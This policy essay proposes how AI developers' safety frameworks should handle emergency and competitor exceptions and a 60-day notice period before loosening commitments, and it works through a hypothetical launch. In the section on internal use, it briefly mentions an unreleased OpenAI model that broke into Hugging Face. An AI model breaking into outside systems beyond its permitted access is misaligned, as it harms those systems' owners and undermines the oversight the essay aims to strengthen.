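A supermajority vote is quick enough for both emergencies and responses to competitors. Six of seven directors could meet within hours and agree to switch off the store. But they might agree almost as easily to follow a rival in weakening a safety policy, because they share an interest in the company's success. Requiring a supermajority helps only if some voters have a reason to oppose the change.

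Outside confirmation would better control the competitor exception. If a rival has released its model, an independent laboratory can test whether the model is dangerous and how well its safeguards work. This might take a few weeks, during which the developer can keep its own safeguards. Testing an unreleased model is much harder, because its owner has no reason to help a competitor loosen a safety policy. A simple solution would be to limit the exception to released models.

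Some of the people who could confirm whether a rival's safeguards are weaker may already be working inside the companies. Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September, and an evaluator who worked with two developers could compare their safeguards without passing secrets between them. Evaluators would need protection against losing their access for unwelcome findings. Their comparison also wouldn't settle whether a rival's weaker safeguards justify taking more risk.

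In the case of the hacked store, an evaluator would have to confirm the emergency afterwards, because a leaking database should not stay online while the evaluator writes a report. A review within a week or two could still establish whether the emergency was real.

Automatic expiry would stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent. Suppose the developer uses the exception on March 1 and gives ordinary notice of the change on the same day. The exception would expire on May 30, when the 90-day notice period ended. People would have had the usual time to respond, and the developer could then adopt the looser rule or let the old one return. The developer would also need to be barred from using the exception again for the same reason, or it could renew the exception every 90 days.

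This works well for the log store, because the developer can build a more secure one and start filling it again. It works less well for a model release, which a developer can't always undo. An exception that permitted irreversible steps would therefore need outside confirmation first, even if the exception later expired.

The least burdensome remedy is to publish each use of an exception on the day it happens. The developer would state which rule it had suspended, why it couldn't wait and when the exception would expire. It could withhold details that would help an attacker, such as which records the thieves had reached, and give them to the evaluators instead. Publication wouldn't stop a company that didn't mind criticism, but people could count how often it used the exception. If a developer claimed an emergency before three launches in a row, its customers, staff and regulators would have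 good reason to doubt the next claim.

Even with all four remedies, the competitor exception would remain easy to trigger, because requiring confirmation that a rival is careless wouldn't reduce the number of careless rivals. A developer could instead cite a rival's conduct as a reason to propose a looser rule and still give the full notice. This would delay the developer by up to 90 days but let critics examine the evidence before the change took effect.

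Common rules would reduce the need for an exception for competitors. РБК-Україна reports that in November 2026 OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, so that careful companies wouldn't suffer commercially. The legislation Amodei outlined would also govern the pace of the whole American industry. Under such rules, an American developer could no longer use careless domestic rivals as an excuse, but it could still point to developers abroad.

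## How should a notice period for loosening AI safety policies be designed?

The details of a notice period matter because a developer that badly wants a looser rule will look for the easiest way around the wait. A good notice period would start when the developer publishes the exact text of its proposed changes, delay only the changes that loosen the policy, and keep models already in development under the old rules for a while. With those protections, 60 days would probably be long enough.

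### What people have already proposed

The idea is almost as old as safety frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended that developers leave room for outside critics and avoid changing their policies "in a rushed or opaque way".

During the argument over Anthropic's May 2025 security change, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a public comment period in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, an AI safety researcher's forum thread. In an online discussion of the Seoul commitments, commenters had earlier suggested that a developer promise not to cross a danger line until it had published a new policy and given the public a set time to examine it. None of these proposals specified a number of days.

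*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic's old promise to update its public policy "before any changes take effect". Adding only the words "at least 60 days" before that phrase would have made the promise a notice period.

The rest of the design below is the author's own synthesis. It combines these proposals with lessons from constitutions, share sales, pensions and mergers.

### Which changes should have to wait?

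*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on what developers change. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure counts changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others as weakenings, but it is still 70% without them. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and only Zhu checked the results by hand.

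All twelve revisions weakened, removed or relocated at least one commitment, and eleven also strengthened or added something. A notice period that delayed the whole document because of one looser clause would therefore have delayed improvements in nearly every revision. A better rule would let the stricter clauses take effect at once and make only the looser ones wait.

Some changes are hard to split, such as replacing 30 days of outside testing with 90 days of testing by the company's own staff. The developer could run both tests during the notice period, which would be expensive but temporary, or keep the old test and switch to the new one when the period ends.

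Someone also has to decide which changes are loosenings. The developer knows best what its clauses mean and can classify changes quickly, but it has an interest in calling a loosening a clarification. Google DeepMind once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example in its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. It later removed the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The new wording gives the company more room to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, though it may also describe the danger better.

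An outside reviewer would be more independent but slower, and might need to see confidential material. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to classify each change, with unclear cases counting as loosenings, and for an outside reviewer to settle disputes. The reviewer could use Zhu's test, which asks whether a change affects any of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
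- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the developer
- how much the developer must disclose
- what must happen as a result

Two other Claude models applied these rules to a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on whether each had become stronger or weaker. A written test therefore seems workable, though lawyers for a company whose launch depended on the result would probably agree less often.

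The rule also has to cover promises that a company moves to other documents. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework, and Zhu found that Anthropic never connected those commitments to the framework when it explained the rewrite. Moving a promise should count as a loosening unless the new document has the same notice period.

### When should the notice period start?

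If the notice period started when the board voted, it could pass without anyone outside the company knowing. If it started with a general announcement, people would know about the change but might have nothing to examine. For example, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, and a 60-day period starting that day would have ended on October 17 with no draft for outsiders to read.

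The notice period should start when the developer publishes the full new text, with every edit marked, and its reasons for the changes. The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) have already promised to explain changes in their approach "through public updates", but with no deadline.

A notice should list the changes to a policy as well as the reasons for them. Developers published some explanation for eight of the revisions that Zhu examined, but these explanations didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. The share that wasn't clearly identified was 70% for loosenings, compared with 52% for changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The proposal doesn't include a waiting period, but it would work well with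 one.

A marked-up text shows every edit, but in a complete rewrite nearly the whole document is marked, so readers also need a list of the changes. More people will read a short summary, but it need not replace the other two. A developer has to know what it changed, so publishing all three takes little extra work. Anthropic published marked-up versions for five of its seven revisions, though not for the February 2026 rewrite, which was the largest.

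The notice rule could also void any loosening that developers leave off the list, which would give them a reason to be thorough. It should require a dated copy that the developer can't alter. Zhu found nine cases of developers replacing a file with a changed one under the same address or version label, and in two of them the changes were material.

### 30, 60 or 90 days?

Two rough measures help in setting the length of a notice period. The first is how long a developer benefits from being ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time a model stays at the top of its capabilities index at about seven weeks in 2026. The second is how long specialists need to criticise a change. Greenblatt published his criticism of Anthropic's narrow security change nine days after the company made it, while the first part of Zvi's criticism of the complete rewrite appeared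 after 36 days.

| Notice period | Left of a 49-day lead if the launch waits | Left after a 9-day response | Left after a 36-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 days | 21 days | None |
| 60 days | None | 51 days | 24 days |
| 90 days | None | 81 days | 54 days |

A thirty-day notice period delays good corrections least and gives critics enough time to deal with a single clause, but not a complete rewrite. Ninety days leaves time for slow critics, a careful reply and another round of changes, but a developer might lose most of two typical leads while it waited.

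The second column deserves limited weight because half of leading models stay ahead for longer than the median, and a model can still make a great deal of money after losing first place. A developer that gives notice early loses nothing under any of the three periods. The length of the wait therefore matters mainly for the scrutiny it allows. The temptation to loosen a policy for a launch needs a separate rule for models in development.

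A notice period of 60 days looks like the best choice if a developer accepts that separate rule, and 90 days is safer if it doesn't. Either number will need revisiting if the pace of launches changes.

### Improving the text after criticism

Restarting the notice period after every edit, as happens when an executive changes a trading plan, would probably discourage developers from responding to criticism. Suppose a framework requires 30 days of outside testing, and the developer gives notice that it will cut this to ten. Critics object, and the developer considers 20 instead. If that change meant waiting another 60 days, it would probably stick to ten. Sweden's parliament can't edit a pending amendment at all, and applying that rule to developers would cause the same problem.

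The notice period should restart only if an edit makes a clause looser than the version in the notice. If no edit restarted it, a developer could give notice of a policy requiring 20 days of testing, then switch to five the day before the change took effect. Under this rule, cutting the testing to five days would restart the period, but raising it above 20 wouldn't.

Developers could exploit a notice period by proposing a looser policy than they want. A company that wanted five days of testing could propose none, wait for complaints and then "compromise" on five. Critics would have spent weeks attacking a proposal that the company never meant to adopt. To limit this, developers should publish the final text at least two weeks before it takes effect. Two weeks is short, but critics would already know the subject.

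Early criticism can persuade a company to change its text. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic promised to revise its leaked draft bill after a backlash from AI safety advocates. METR also edited its 2023 post a month after publishing it, because readers worried that it presented voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation. METR dated the edit and kept a link to the original, and a developer should do the same with each draft.

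### When should an unused notice lapse?

If notices didn't expire, a developer could give notice of every loosening it might want and use each one when convenient, perhaps years later. Merger clearances last a year, but that is too long here because, at the current pace, a year is more than seven times as long as a developer's typical lead. A developer should have about 30 days after the notice period to adopt the change, and adopting it should require a second board vote. If the board doesn't vote for the change in that time, the proposal should lapse.

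A company could still file the same notice every month so that it always had one ready. It should therefore have to wait 90 days after a proposal lapses before repeating it. With a 60-day notice period, the company could then adopt the looser rule during only 30 days in every 180. Some companies would still keep filing, but everyone could see from their repeated notices which safeguard they wanted to drop.

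### Models already in development

The simplest approach is to apply the looser rule to every model once the notice period ends. Cotton-Barratt argued that a developer often learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it. It would be odd if the developer could then correct a mistake in the rule for every model except the one that revealed it.

But that is also when the developer has the most to gain from weakening the rule. Zvi preferred Anthropic's open break with its pledge, especially to a silent policy change just before a release. Keeping models in development under the old rule would remove the reason for such a last-minute change.

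A sensible middle course is to keep the old rule for a limited time for models already in development when the developer gives notice. These models would have to meet the old rule until 180 days after the notice, which is more than three times the median lead. After that, they could use the looser rule like any other model. A mistaken requirement would then delay a launch by months at worst.

The rule needs to define clearly when a model's development starts. The start of the main training run would be harder to manipulate than the first safety test, which a developer can delay. The protection should also cover any model built from a protected one. Otherwise the developer could retrain a protected model slightly, rename it and claim that it was new.

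The notice period should also cover internal use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy dangerous models covers models used inside the company. A developer with similar wording could start using a model internally under a looser standard while the public waited for the notice period to end. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face hadn't been released, so applying the old rule only at public launch may be too late.

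The best argument for exempting internal use is that staff have to run a model to test it and build safeguards. A framework can allow that from the start without letting the whole company use the model for ordinary work. OpenAI already separates the research stage from internal deployment, when employees use a model for practical work. It requires a safety review before a model moves to internal deployment. The old rule could apply at that review and again before public release.

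### Answering the critics

The developer should have to answer the main objections, and say which ones it accepted and why it rejected the others. Otherwise, it could wait out a 60-day notice period without considering any of them. It could answer each argument once, however many people made it, because answering every comment separately would waste time, especially now that AI models can write thousands of them.

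*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) did part of this. Its final version describes the changes made after feedback on a draft, including a clarification that the legal protections it discusses were for outside researchers, not AI companies.

A reply also matters because good criticism takes a lot of work. Greenblatt described his own as "quite time consuming and costly" and wrote that he had kept some concerns about AI companies private for that reason. If developers ignored such work, fewer people would do it. With a 60-day notice period, the developer could publish its reply and final text together on day 46. Zvi's response took 36 days, which would have left the developer ten days to write its reply.

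The developer could still reply politely and change nothing. The board should at least have to read the reply before its second vote, so that the directors can't later claim nobody warned them.

### Protecting the rule itself

The notice rule should cover any attempt to delete it, shorten the period, narrow the definition of a loosening or widen an exception. An emergency exception should never allow changes to the rule itself without notice, because an emergency might justify suspending one safeguard but not abolishing notice for all of them.

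The same 60 days may not be enough when a company wants to delete the notice requirement itself. It could announce the deletion when it had no particular loosening in mind and critics had little to complain about. After 60 days, it could weaken any safety policy without warning. Requiring 120 days would give people more time to notice, but only an outside constraint, such as a law or the company's charter, could give them more power to stop the deletion.

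### A launch 50 days away

Suppose a developer is testing a model that it wants to release on day 50. Its framework prohibits the release until an outside firm has confirmed that employees can't steal the model's weights. On day 0, the security team reports that the model will fail this check on day 50, because the necessary work will take until day 120. If the model launches on time, the developer expects to lead its rivals for seven weeks, until day 99.

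| Day | No rule | 30 days' notice | 90 days' notice, with models in development protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company keeps the problem secret | The company keeps the problem secret | The company publishes a looser security rule |
| 20 | Nothing public happens | The company publishes a looser security rule | Specialists are examining the text |
| 49 | The board drops the requirement | Critics have had 29 days | Critics have had 49 days |
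| 50 | The model launches | The looser rule takes effect and the model launches | The model fails the check and the launch is postponed |
| 90 | The model has been public for 40 days | The model has been public for 40 days | The looser rule takes effect for new models only |
| 120 | The model has been public for 70 days | The model has been public for 70 days | The model passes the old check and launches |

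Without a rule, the developer has little to evade, and the easiest way to evade it is to call the change minor. If the requirement is in a framework covered by one of the state laws, the developer can publish the change as late as day 79. If the requirement is only in a voluntary policy, the developer may argue that it has no legal duty to publish the change.

A 30-day notice period doesn't delay this launch, because the developer knew about the problem 50 days ahead. It can give notice on a busy news day around day 20 and hide the clause in a long rewrite full of improvements. A critic as fast as Greenblatt would respond on day 29, leaving three weeks to pressure the company before launch. One who took 36 days would publish on day 56, six days after the launch. A complete list of changes would make the clause easier to find but wouldn't stop the company from waiting until around day 20 to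 give notice.

If the developer discovered the problem on day 35 and gave notice immediately, the looser rule couldn't take effect until day 65, which would delay the launch by 15 days. The developer might try to avoid such delays by keeping a general notice about security in reserve, but the expiry date and the requirement to publish an exact text would make that harder.

Under the third rule, the developer can't launch until day 120, when its expected lead has gone. A 90-day wait alone would have let it launch on day 90, without adequate security and with nine days of its lead left. The protection for models in development matters more here than the length of the notice period, because with 60 days' notice and the same protection, this model would still launch on day 120.

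The developer can launch a day earlier for every day it saves on the work, so the rule also gives it a good reason to hire more security staff, which is probably the best result the rule could have.

Its other options are less attractive for the public:

- **A private launch.** It could give the model to 50 large customers on day 50 and call this a test. The framework would have to treat any use by customers for ordinary work as a release.
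- **An earlier notice.** If it had foreseen the problem before training began, it could have given notice then, and the model would have escaped the protection. This is partly how the rule is supposed to work, since the public would have learned of the plan long before the launch.
- **A generous interpretation.** It could find a firm willing to say that employees "can't steal" the weights if stealing them would be difficult. No text would change, so no notice period would apply.

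The last of these is the hardest to prevent. The framework could name the firm in advance and count a change of firm as a loosening, but a security check will always involve some judgement. An outside evaluator who sees the firm's evidence would help more than another clause about notice.

### What the rule would cost

The most obvious drawback of a notice period is that it would delay good corrections. Anthropic would probably object, since a spokesperson defended the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy by pointing to the need to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy", according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. This concern is reasonable because a mistaken safety rule can waste staff time that would be better spent elsewhere.

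Under a 60-day notice period, a company could still revise its policy more than six times a year, because notices can run at the same time and stricter clauses don't have to wait. Anthropic revised its policy four more times in the 134 days after the rewrite, and could still have done so under a notice rule, with each loosening taking effect two months later. The delay is also short compared with how long some rules last. Much of the framework that OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026 dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

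A more serious problem is that a notice period can encourage developers to make vague promises, which seldom need loosening. Suppose a developer can promise either "30 days of testing by an outside laboratory" or just "appropriate testing". It sees a 20% chance that it will need to drop the specific promise, and waiting out the notice period would then cost it $100 million, so making that promise has an expected cost of $20 million. If the better reputation it would gain is worth only $10 million, it will choose the vague version.

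Companies already have reasons to be vague, and a notice period would add another. The rule could protect existing promises by counting it as a loosening when a company replaces a number with a word like "appropriate", but it couldn't make a company write a precise promise in the first place.

A notice period might lead some developers to make fewer safety promises or none. Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports that Anthropic had hoped its original policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones. Rivals would have less reason to copy a promise if they had to wait two months before loosening it. A law could apply the same notice period to every large developer, so that careful companies weren't the only ones bound by it. The law would also need to set minimum standards for the contents of frameworks, or the notice period would have less effect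 on companies whose frameworks contained few commitments.

Developers could also make some promises provisional. A company unsure about a new kind of test could promise to run it for one year, publishing the end date when it makes the promise. Letting the promise expire on that date wouldn't count as a loosening, but dropping it earlier would. A company could abuse this by making all its promises provisional, though readers could easily see this. For a new and uncertain safeguard, a firm promise for a year is probably better than a vague one that lasts indefinitely.
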